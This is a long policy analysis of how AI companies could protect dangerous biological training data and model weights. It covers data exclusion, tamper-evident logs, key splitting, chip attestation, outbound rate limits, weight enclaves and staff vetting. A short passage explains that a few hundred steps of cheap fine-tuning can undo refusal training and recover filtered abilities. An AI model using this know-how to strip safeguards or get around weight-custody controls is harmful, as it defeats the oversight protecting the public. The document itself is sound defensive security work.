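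Committees can also be slow and arbitrary in ordinary times. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem obscure or aimed at blocking unpopular research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues use this experience to argue for guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to a neutral body. A deadline is useful only if the rules also specify what happens when a committee misses it. Approving late requests automatically would be risky for BDL-4 data, but refusing them automatically would give a slow committee no reason to hurry. Sending them to the appeal body would avoid both problems.

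Nobody can recall data that is already public, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) emphasised, and this limit is the hardest to overcome. Restricting only new data works within it but leaves a great deal of data uncontrolled. Public databases hold large numbers of viral sequences, so BDL-1 controls would do little for known viruses. Controls could matter more for functional data, which takes skill and money to produce, and for experiments that nobody has done yet. They would also have to be introduced soon. Axios reported that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets, and controls that became law next year would not cover a dataset released without restrictions this year.

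### Guard the data or leave it out?

A company could avoid much of this trouble by never training on dangerous data. Unlike refusal training, exclusion still limits the model after a theft. If the model never learned virology, for example, the thief has to supply the missing data and train it again. Exclusion also does little harm to the model's performance in other areas, judging by the ESM3 and October results.

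General language models show the same pattern. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal training. In one earlier study of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, attackers needed up to 10,000 steps to recover what filtering had removed, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this longer attack would cost under $100 for someone with a suitable dataset. Computing costs therefore offer hardly any protection at these sizes, although they might for much larger models.

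The missing data is therefore the main obstacle for an attacker, and exclusion works best when access to the excluded data is also restricted. If an attacker can download the excluded sequences, as with most viral proteins, undoing the exclusion may cost only $80. If the excluded data consists of unpublished BDL-4 measurements in a trusted research environment, the attacker would have to steal them or repeat the experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar argument for open models, which developers could release with less worry if outsiders couldn't get the data needed to restore their dangerous abilities.

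Excluding dangerous data from training also gives up its benefits. Black and colleagues note that weakening a model's abilities with viruses could hold back vaccine design. Doctors also use harmless viruses to carry genes into the cells of people with genetic disorders (The New York Times, 2026). To support this work, a company could train a general model without the data and a specialist model with it, and let only approved researchers query the specialist model. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the full version for trusted users.

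Excluding dangerous data is usually the better choice for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control its use after release. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the choice depends more on whether the data would help enough legitimate users to justify guarding it. If the training data is kept secret, though, outsiders cannot easily judge the model's abilities, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns.

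A company that leaves dangerous data out of training must still keep some of it to check that the exclusion worked. EvolutionaryScale needed lists of the sequences to remove, viral measurements for its tests, and a model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. The lists came largely from public databases, so a leak would do little harm. A company that removed unpublished measurements would have a much more sensitive list. The unfiltered model is more worrying still, because it has the ability EvolutionaryScale decided not to release.

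The company may also need a copy of the public model fine-tuned on the missing data, and it should grade both models like any other weights. It could delete them after testing and keep only the scores, but it would have to retrain them if a better test appeared. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, their filtered and removed datasets, and their fine-tuning code.

An AI company may also hold dangerous files that the BDLs don't describe. The levels cover sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, so a log of a successful jailbreak that contains instructions for growing a virus would fall into BDL-0 and need no protection under the scheme. The company would need its own rule for such text, based on how much the text would help a person as well as a model.

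### Chemical, nuclear and cyber data

The BDL definitions name only viruses. A literal reading would put measurements of anthrax bacteria in BDL-0, even though the live bacterium is a Tier 1 select agent. Data on nerve agents, uranium enrichment and software flaws would also be BDL-0. The method could still be extended to these fields by identifying the ability that causes concern, working out which data gives models that ability, and testing the answer on models trained with and without that data.

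The controls would have to differ by field, however. American law already classifies much of the most sensitive information about nuclear weapons, so a commercial developer should rarely have it. A new grade would mainly help with unclassified material that becomes dangerous when combined. In chemistry, the same table of toxicity measurements may be essential for making safer medicines and useful for finding poisons, so a trusted research environment would suit it well. Data on unpatched software flaws needs strict protection at first, but its grade can usually fall as users install the fixes.

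## Can chain of custody work for a file that can be copied?

Once a company has graded a file, it has to keep track of it. Handlers of dangerous materials do this with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each item and when. Nuclear plants also measure their stock to check that it matches the record.

### The material balance

To make the comparison, a plant adds what it received to its opening stock, then subtracts what it shipped and what staff measured at the end of the period. The remainder is material unaccounted for. NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, a guide to the rules for American civilian plants, calls it the "inventory difference".

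Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched material, receives 20, ships 15 and measures 104.6 at the end:

100 + 20 − 15 − 104.6 = 0.4 kg

The missing 400 grams might be stuck in a pipe, or someone might have stolen it. To judge which is more likely, the plant calculates the standard error of the difference, which combines the uncertainties of all the measurements. Under the limits that NRC listed in 2021, a plant with the most sensitive material had to investigate a difference that exceeded both three standard errors and 300 grams of uranium-235. If the standard error was 100 grams, 400 grams would exceed both limits. If it was 200 grams, the plant could attribute the same 400 grams to measurement error. Measurement error can also hide a theft, so even a difference of zero is not evidence that nothing was stolen.

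Sealed containers are simpler because staff can count them. If a store holds only countable items, the difference between its records and the physical count should be exactly zero. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material unaccounted for* treats any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake.

A file looks like the ideal countable item, since a computer can count copies exactly and none of them gets stuck in a pipe. Suppose a server holds one copy of a model's weights at the start of the month, and the company neither receives nor ships any. An engineer secretly copies the file to a portable drive and takes it home. At the end of the month the server still holds one copy:

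1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

The answer would be the same if the engineer had taken ten copies or none. Better measurement can't help, because the theft changed nothing the company measures. Leonid Smirnov had to keep his uranium thefts within his institute's waste allowance, but someone who copies weights can ignore the accounts.

Counting copies still helps the company find ones it has forgotten. If a search of its storage finds three copies where the records list two, recorded copies minus found copies is −1, which a nuclear accountant would read as an unexplained gain. The count leaves out any copy on a machine the company doesn't search.

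Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes how nuclear operators combine measurement with containment and surveillance, such as seals on containers and cameras in the rooms that hold them. Containment and surveillance carry over to files much better than measurement does. For a file, they mean recording who opens it, guarding its decryption keys and controlling every route it could leave by.

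### Hashes and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the sender and recipient calculate the same hash, they can be confident that the file wasn't damaged or altered on the way.

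A perfect copy of a file has the same hash as the original, so the hash can't be used to tell how many copies exist. It is useful after a leak, because a match identifies which version of a model was leaked. But changing one weight or compressing the file changes the hash, so a thief can easily prevent a match.

A log can record who read the file, from which machine and with whose approval. Bruce Ivins could leave withdrawals out of his flask's log because he kept the log himself. A computer can write the entries automatically and sign each one with a secret key, so nobody without the key can forge one.

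Each entry can also include the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator later alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so the administrator has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Someone who controlled the signing key could do that. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, because a rewritten log would not match the outside copy.

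A log built this way is tamper-evident. An auditor who samples it can check that the entries have not changed since the outsider received the hash, but cannot confirm that the log is complete. For example, an engineer could remove a disk from a rack and read it on another machine without creating an entry. The company therefore needs to make the file unreadable to anyone who bypasses the logging system.

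### Keys and hardware proofs

Encryption scrambles a file so that a thief who copies it without the key gets nothing usable. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a company that encrypts two terabytes of weights can concentrate its strictest custody on the key.

However, the key that decrypts the weights can also be copied, and it is short enough to write on a scrap of paper. Companies can keep the key in special hardware that uses it without revealing it. A machine that needs the weights sends a request, and the hardware checks the request against its rules, logs it and unlocks the file. The log shows every use of the key, as long as no copy exists elsewhere.

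A company can also split a key so that no one person can use it alone. In the simplest scheme, one custodian holds a random number as long as the key, and the other holds the result of combining that number with the key, bit by bit. Either share alone looks like random noise, but together they give back the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests splitting secrets as one way to enforce two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive weights. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest Security Level by 2028 or 2029.

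A processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full control of the machine could read them at that moment. The draft calls for AI chips that stay secure even if an attacker controls the host computer. The chip decrypts the weights internally, blocks the host from the memory that holds them, and encrypts any outgoing data before the host can see it.

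Whoever holds the key to the weights needs evidence that it is going to a chip like this. The chip can provide that evidence through attestation. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes its own software and signs the hash with a protected signing key. The computer that stores the key to the weights checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If the signature is valid and the hash is on the list, the computer sends the key to the weights in a form that only that chip can use.

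Attestation is good evidence that a genuine chip started with approved software, but it doesn't prove that the software is harmless or that nobody has opened the chip and attached a probe. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's main processor, and that manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

The draft also raises the concern that an attacker could leak the weights by chaining together operations that are each harmless alone. The chip could check the order of the operations, or the company could bundle them into larger programs and verify each bundle. The draft leaves open whether either method could handle real training. According to the draft, chip makers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

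### Limits on outbound data

If the other controls fail, the size of the weights can still slow a thief down. A company can fit the network exit with hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. An attacker who has taken over the computers inside can't raise that cap with software. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave.

| File | At 1 MB per second | At 10 MB per second | At 100 MB per second |
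| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model, 2 TB | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| Compressed copy, 0.5 TB | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Small model, 10 GB | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Table of laboratory data, 10 MB | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |

The limit caps how much data the company could have lost, even if nobody noticed the attack at the time. If investigators find that an intruder had access for a week, then at one megabyte per second, no more than 605 gigabytes could have left through that exit. That is less than a third of the full model but more than the whole compressed copy, so the company should base the limit on the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

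Legitimate traffic slows the theft further. An attacker who hides the weights in 1% of the permitted traffic needs more than six years to copy out the full model. Using the whole allowance is much faster, but it crowds out everyone else's work, which somebody should notice. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to monitor the traffic as well as cap it.

A low limit on outgoing data is practical only if the work inside produces little output. A token of text takes roughly four bytes, so one megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens per second, which could be plenty for a research team. But sending 50 tokens per second to each of 100,000 customers would require 20 megabytes per second, and at that rate the full model could be copied out in 28 hours.

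The draft suggests that the company could reduce the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining experimental results before sending them out. A powerful model could also send out only a plan, which less capable models elsewhere would carry out. The draft sets no figure for the limit because the limit depends on the model's size and the attackers the company expects.

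Someone could copy out a ten-megabyte table of virus measurements in ten seconds, so dangerous training data needs the checks on individual results that a trusted research environment provides.

A network limit also doesn't stop someone with a portable drive. Copying two terabytes to a fast, pocket-sized drive at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. If the thief then travels by car for an hour, the weights move at an average of more than 500 megabytes per second during the trip.

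### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft combines these controls in a weight enclave, an isolated set of machines that is the only place where protected weights may be used. The enclave sits inside a company network that has no connection to outside networks. It should contain only systems that have to read the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or examine its internal workings.

Suppose a researcher wants to study which parts of a model are active when it reads about viruses. They can't log in to the enclave and experiment, because the draft bans interactive programming there. Instead, they write the analysis code on the larger network and submit it for testing. After the company approves and signs the code, the enclave's chips run it and a summary of the results comes out through the speed-limited exit. If the researcher spots a mistake, the corrected code has to go through the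 same process. This would be a big change for people used to trying an idea and seeing the result within minutes.

The same separation applies to research by AI systems. A model may write and run experiments, but only on confined machines outside the enclave, where its code can't reach the weights directly.

Physical security has to prevent the leaks that the network limit can't. Each enclave is kept on a single site, inside an area with no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielded cabinets block electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the machines are processing.

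The draft allows a company to have several enclaves but not to connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the speed-limited exit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as portable drives, even though an unauthorised drive is one of the easiest ways to steal weights.

This rule makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Machines that train a model together usually combine their updates after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of updates at two bytes each would be two terabytes, which would take 23 days to pass through an exit limited to one megabyte per second. Compression would not shorten that nearly enough. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that separate sites could do reinforcement learning and exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. They acknowledge that training across sites may be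 infeasible under their rules.

The alternative is to connect the enclaves over an encrypted link. The draft already allows such links between other parts of the network if they use at least two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. It leaves open whether even this would protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

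The SL5 network also has no public connections, a limitation that matters more to a company that sells access to its models. It has none because the draft is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and at that stage much of a model's value would come from work inside the company. To sell access to the same model, the company would need another copy on machines that customers could reach, and a thief would probably target that copy.

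OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it contains models in sandboxed environments during research. A sandbox restricts what a model can reach while it runs, but it does not by itself stop an employee with access to the weights from copying them, so it is a weaker protection than an enclave.

### The internet's root key

The root signing key is a digital secret that has been under close physical custody since 2010. It is at the top of the system that lets computers check whether internet address records are genuine, so anyone who copied it could forge records that would pass those checks. The key's custodian is Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

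About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in a secure room to use the key. They follow a published script while witnesses check each step and cameras record the session for anyone to watch online. The key stays inside a tamper-resistant device, which can go back into its safe after each ceremony because the signatures last until the next one.

Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) divides the work among several roles, including ceremony administrators, witnesses, people who control the safes, and people who hold shares of a recovery key. The policy describes most operations on the key as manual and treats control by several people as a core principle. When someone leaves, the operator must end their access as soon as possible and change any lock combinations.

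An AI company could use similar ceremonies for rare events, such as creating the key that encrypts a new model, moving weights to another site or destroying them. It couldn't hold one each time it used the weights. The root key makes a few signatures and goes back to the safe, but a commercial model uses its weights for every token it produces, on many chips and at all hours. People couldn't witness all of that use, so the company has to rely on automatic controls for it and have people witness changes to those controls.

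A theft of the root key is also easier to remedy. Its operator can introduce a new key and tell the world's computers to stop trusting the old one, although this is slow and disruptive. Stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does. Changing the encryption key after an engineer leaves locks the engineer out of the company's copies, but not out of a decrypted copy they have already taken.

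### Carrying weights by hand

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards arrived at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Keating (2026) described the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, for the news site Vox, in a passage that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, but the details of the journey rest on Keating's reporting.

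A locked case and an armed guard protect a drive against robbery but do nothing about a copy made before the drive went into the case. A careful transfer would combine the select agent programme's paperwork with encryption.

Suppose a company has approved the transfer of a two-terabyte model to another site. Two people encrypt the weights with a key made for this transfer, record the hash of the encrypted file and seal the drive in a numbered case. Each courier signs for the case, but the key stays with the sender. Two recipients check the seal and the hash, then connect the drive. The sender releases the key only after getting proof of which software the receiving chips are running. The recipients then confirm that the model works and destroy or return the drive.

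If the encrypted drive is stolen in transit, the sender withholds the key and the thief can't read the two terabytes on it. A courier who secretly copies the drive and delivers it on time can't read the copy either without the key. A vial of anthrax has no comparable safeguard, because anyone who opens it can grow the bacteria inside.

After delivery, the custody record is complete, but there is one more copy of the model. The recipient's administrators control the machines that hold it, and a developer is unlikely to see much of what happens on a customer's classified network. The sender's log may therefore end when the recipient signs for the case, just before daily use of the weights begins.

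### Getting rid of old drives

Data centres regularly replace worn-out drives, some of which will have held weights. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is stored, so the contents can remain until new data overwrites them. Overwriting a solid-state drive may still miss some data, because the drive moves data around internally and has spare areas the computer can't reach.

If every copy of the weights on the drives was encrypted, the company can destroy the key instead, which makes all the copies that depend on it unreadable at once, including any that staff have forgotten. This fails if someone has kept a copy of the key, or if a program has written decrypted weights to a disk, such as in a crash report. For its most dangerous models, a company should therefore shred the drives as well, with two people checking the serial numbers. It also shouldn't return a failed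 drive to the manufacturer for a refund.

The SL5 draft sets no rules for disposal because it focuses on measures that take years to prepare. But it builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and that catalogue requires organisations to wipe or destroy storage media before disposal.

The material balance works well for the drives themselves, because a thief who takes one leaves a gap. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 400 drives that have held protected weights, adds 60, destroys 45 and counts 414 at the end:

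400 + 60 − 45 − 414 = 1

Drives are countable items, so measurement error can't explain the missing one. The company has to find out who last handled it, which files it held and whether anyone else could read them.

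## Who should have access, and does vetting work?

A company has to decide who may use a dangerous file before it can log or limit their use. Governments split this decision into three parts when they protect secrets, because a trustworthy person may still have no reason to open a particular file.

### Clearance, compartments and need-to-know

For a clearance, an investigator looks into an employee's background, and an official decides how sensitive the material they handle may be. A compartment is a separate body of material with its own list of approved people, and a clearance alone doesn't put anyone on that list. Under need-to-know, even an approved person may open a file only when their current work requires it.

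Suppose a company keeps its model weights in one compartment and the results of its biological weapons tests in another. A server engineer and a biologist hold the same clearance, but the engineer can't read the test results and the biologist can't read the weights. When the engineer moves to a billing project, the company should remove their access to the weights that day, even though the engineer's clearance is still valid. The chief executive may hold the highest clearance but never have a task that involves reading raw weights.

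A background investigation may expose an applicant with a false identity. Compartments limit how much a disloyal employee who passed every check can take. Need-to-know rules remove access that people keep from old jobs, a common problem in organisations that rarely update their access lists.

Relying on clearance alone gives up most of this protection. One rule in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* restricts sensitive data by clearance level. On its own, that rule would open every dataset at a given level to everyone cleared for it. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave a similar gap in the rule on who may enter the most secure rooms without an escort. Under the NIST control behind that rule, an organisation can require a clearance, a formal approval, a need for access or any combination of these, and they chose only the clearance. A cleared employee from an unrelated project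 would qualify, so the company would need other rules to limit what that person could do inside.

Some AI companies have started to compartmentalise their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. At Meta, staff from other departments can't enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

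### The five Sensitivity Levels

The SL5 draft would assign every position in a company a Sensitivity Level (SenL), based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical security systems. The company would review these levels every year. Checks, monitoring and personal obligations would increase with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
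| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form; new screening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | More than SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and their references | More than SenL-3 | Also report travel; accept two-person approval |
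| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Same as SenL-4; new screening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Also follow special custody rules; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US government security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, so it can't search intelligence files. It also relies on applicants to answer honestly, a weakness that helped Bruce Ivins keep his clearance.

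A promotion to a more sensitive job or a warning from the monitoring triggers a new screening. The company can suspend the person's access while it investigates a warning. The draft allows provisional access before vetting is complete if other safeguards compensate, but it leaves those safeguards and the detailed definitions of the levels to a separate framework document.

At least one of the two people who approve an operation on protected weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure rooms unescorted. A SenL-4 engineer or a visiting repair worker needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do. Because two authorised people must be in the rooms at all times, each site needs 336 hours of custodians' work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. A company with several sites would therefore need dozens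 of people at the level where vetting matters most.

The draft mentions restrictions on people who leave only for SenL-5, and doesn't specify them. Confidentiality obligations can continue after someone resigns, but California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a former custodian could probably start work at a rival the next week. A SenL-4 researcher may know as much as a custodian about how a model works, so a company would be unwise to end all obligations for everyone below SenL-5 when they leave.

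### Help from government investigators

Thiergart and colleagues call the Sensitivity Levels the strongest imitation of government clearance that private companies can feasibly run, but doubt that they would stop the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, an online version of the draft's vetting rule, therefore offers the alternative of a formal partnership in which government officials investigate staff and judge the results. The Task Force says this would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority. The online version leaves out the disclosure form and describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research.

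In their 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues described three ways the government could help.

| Route | How it would work | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full clearance | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates staff in sensitive jobs, then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases | Open only to US citizens |
| Tailored investigation | The government runs selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, and the company decides what to do with the findings | Needs new legal authority and procedures |
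| Name check | The company submits names, and an agency compares them with security databases and answers pass or fail | Finds only people who are already in the databases |

Two of their precedents resemble the name check. Port workers must pass identity, criminal history and terrorism checks before they can enter secure areas. The government also used to compare the names of chemical plant staff with its terrorist watchlist, and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. It is hard to say how much danger this averted without knowing how many people were screened or what the ten went on to do. But the screening does show that the government held relevant information the plants could not have found themselves.

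In June 2026, President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists help with personnel vetting as an optional part of these partnerships, so an agency could meet the deadline by sharing threat intelligence without helping to vet anyone.

Vetting capacity may be less of an obstacle than it was. Mitch and colleagues warned in 2025 that the clearance agency already had a substantial backlog. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency was using AI to make many small decisions and pass them to a human. Faster checks would shorten the risky period of provisional access but would not necessarily be better at identifying dangerous people.

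### Does vetting identify dangerous people?

After the FBI named Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone who handled select agents should go through reliability checks like those for nuclear workers. The board's 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, advised against a new national programme because the evidence that such checks could identify people who intended harm was too limited to justify the burden on laboratories. The board preferred to improve the existing federal assessment and encourage scientists to report worrying behaviour. The government later introduced continuing suitability assessments anyway, but only for Tier 1 agents.

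The board's finding doesn't mean that vetting fails, because malicious insiders are too rare for a laboratory's record to show whether its programme works.

The same rarity causes trouble for any company that screens all of its staff. Suppose 5 of its 5,000 employees would steal weights if they could. A screen catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be impressive accuracy for a prediction about human behaviour. It finds 4 of the 5. It also flags 5% of the other 4,995 employees, or about 250 innocent people. The chance that a flagged employee is dangerous is:

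4 ÷ (4 + 250) = 1.6%

A company that dismissed everyone the screen flagged would lose about 60 innocent employees for each dangerous one. The screen is still useful because a flag raises the chance that an employee is dangerous from 0.1% to 1.6%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.02%. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, and perhaps a temporary pause in access, but is very poor grounds for an accusation.

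Checking the flagged employees a second time would clear most of the innocent ones, but it would also clear some who are dangerous. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 3 of the 4 dangerous employees and clear all but 12 or 13 of the innocent ones. About one in five of those still under suspicion would then be dangerous, but the two checks together would have missed nearly 2 of the original 5.

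Repeated screening also raises the chance that an innocent employee is wrongly flagged. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag in five screens is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). A SenL-5 custodian would reach the fifth screen in a little over four years. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Screens may flag the same person every time for the same foreign relative or old debt, which spares other staff but is worse for that employee.

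Restricting access to people who need it is the easiest way to reduce these errors. If only 200 employees can reach the weights, the same screen wrongly flags about 10 people, few enough for the company to investigate each case properly. Restricting access also reduces the number of possible thieves.

The polygraph is one of the few screening tools whose accuracy researchers have tried to measure. It records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Academies, 2003) found that polygraphs could tell lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly, when the questions concerned a specific incident and the people tested were untrained in beating the test. Very little of the research covered employee screening, which is harder because the examiner doesn't know what an employee might be hiding.

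The committee worked through an example in which 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, take a polygraph test that is more accurate than the committee expected real ones to be. If the test were sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. Reducing that number to about 40 would mean missing 8 of the 10 spies. The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening. It accepted that a polygraph might deter some people or prompt confessions, whether or not the machine works. A 1988 federal law forbids most private American employers from using polygraphs for routine screening.

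Vetting is more reliable when it checks facts. An employer can confirm whether an applicant is who they say they are, held the jobs they list and has an undisclosed post at a foreign institute, and the applicant can correct a mistake with a document. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts.

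The same filing warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure staff after they join, which no check at hiring can detect. Mitch and colleagues add that government databases focus on terrorism and espionage, so searching them may miss an employee who is careless or short of money.

### How much protection does a second person add?

The two-person rule doesn't require anyone to predict who will turn out to be disloyal. Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 is disloyal and the company picks two at random to approve a copy of the weights. The chance that both are disloyal is:

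0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one pair in a million, a thousand times better than relying on one person. The calculation assumes that the second person reads each request carefully. If they approve 30% of requests unread, a disloyal requester succeeds whenever one of those comes up, or when the approver is also disloyal:

0.001 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0003

The risk is now 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times higher than with a careful approver and only about three times lower than with no approver. Better vetting of approvers would hardly help, since the risk would still be 3 in 10,000 if they were all loyal. Reducing the share of requests approved unread from 30% to 1% would cut the risk to about 1 in 90,000. Vetting requesters also helps. If the 80% screen removed four-fifths of the disloyal ones, the risk with 30% of requests approved unread would fall to 0.6 in 10,000.

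A disloyal employee who can try repeatedly has much better odds. If each request has a 30% chance of going through unread, five requests give an 83% chance that at least one does. The company can prevent this by investigating any refused request that looks suspicious before the same person may submit another. It could also submit occasional test requests that a careful reader should refuse, which would measure the unread rate directly.

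The calculation also assumes that the two people don't know each other. Five disloyal employees in a company of 5,000 form ten possible pairs, and if they know each other, they can arrange to approve each other's requests. An employee acting alone could pick a friend, or a manager known for approving requests without checking them carefully. Assigning approvers at random makes both tactics harder. The NIST control that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating approval duties for the same reason.

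### What compartments cost research

Research ideas are much harder to confine than weights or laboratory data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work on weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. An idea may be short enough to explain over lunch, and it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts they consulted considered leaks through people and poor internal processes highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many of these leaks would be accidental, such as a careless answer at a conference.

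Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartments, which get stricter over five levels of protection. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice and add little work. The third adds formal data classification and a programme against insider threats, which they think leading companies could probably begin today. The top two may involve isolated offices, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these two levels to change how a company operates, and expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply than it does for weights.

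Compartments hurt research because people often don't know in advance which colleague has the information they need. An engineer who has found a cheaper way to train models can't ask for access to a related result in another compartment without knowing it exists. Two teams may repeat the same failed experiment. Safety staff may also miss a danger that would be obvious to anyone who could see both projects.

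According to the study, better methods reduced the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance, halving it about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, if compartments delayed each new idea by two months, a company would need about 19% more computing power for the same results. Nobody has measured how long compartments delay ideas in an AI company, so the two months are only an illustration.

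Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose RAND's fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its ideas. This combination is attractive for handling rules because it puts the heaviest restrictions on the few people who can copy a dangerous file and leaves most researchers free to talk to each other. The second level would not be enough, however, for a method that could itself help someone build a dangerous model cheaply.

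### Foreign staff

Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden of strict vetting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article that argues for careful vetting over exclusion, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Restricting sensitive jobs to US citizens would shut out many of them and encourage others to work elsewhere.

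On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

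The legal basis for such restrictions predates the AI industry. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. Defence and chip companies have handled this for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may see what. Just Security proposes similar plans for AI, with three levels of vetting. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about their foreign ties, and the few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face the most thorough investigation.

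One set of arms export rules already considers a person's contacts rather than nationality alone. Screening under these rules covers regular travel to certain countries, business interests there and continuing contact with their agents or citizens. This is fairer than a ban, but an engineer who phones her parents in Shanghai every Sunday also has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. An investigator has to distinguish that kind of contact from a relationship that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, because a simple questionnaire can't.

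Vetting doesn't remove the need for licences either. A company must apply separately for each foreign employee whose job involves controlled technology, and keep that person away from the work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens when the technology is military. Just Security concludes that companies may have to exclude these employees from certain weapons tests, but argues that they could still use the models for other work.

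### Employment law, surveillance and whistleblowing

Employment law limits how much a company can find out about job candidates and how secretly it can investigate them. California employers may not ask about criminal convictions on an initial job application. If they hire an outside firm to investigate someone's character, they must describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because employers shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

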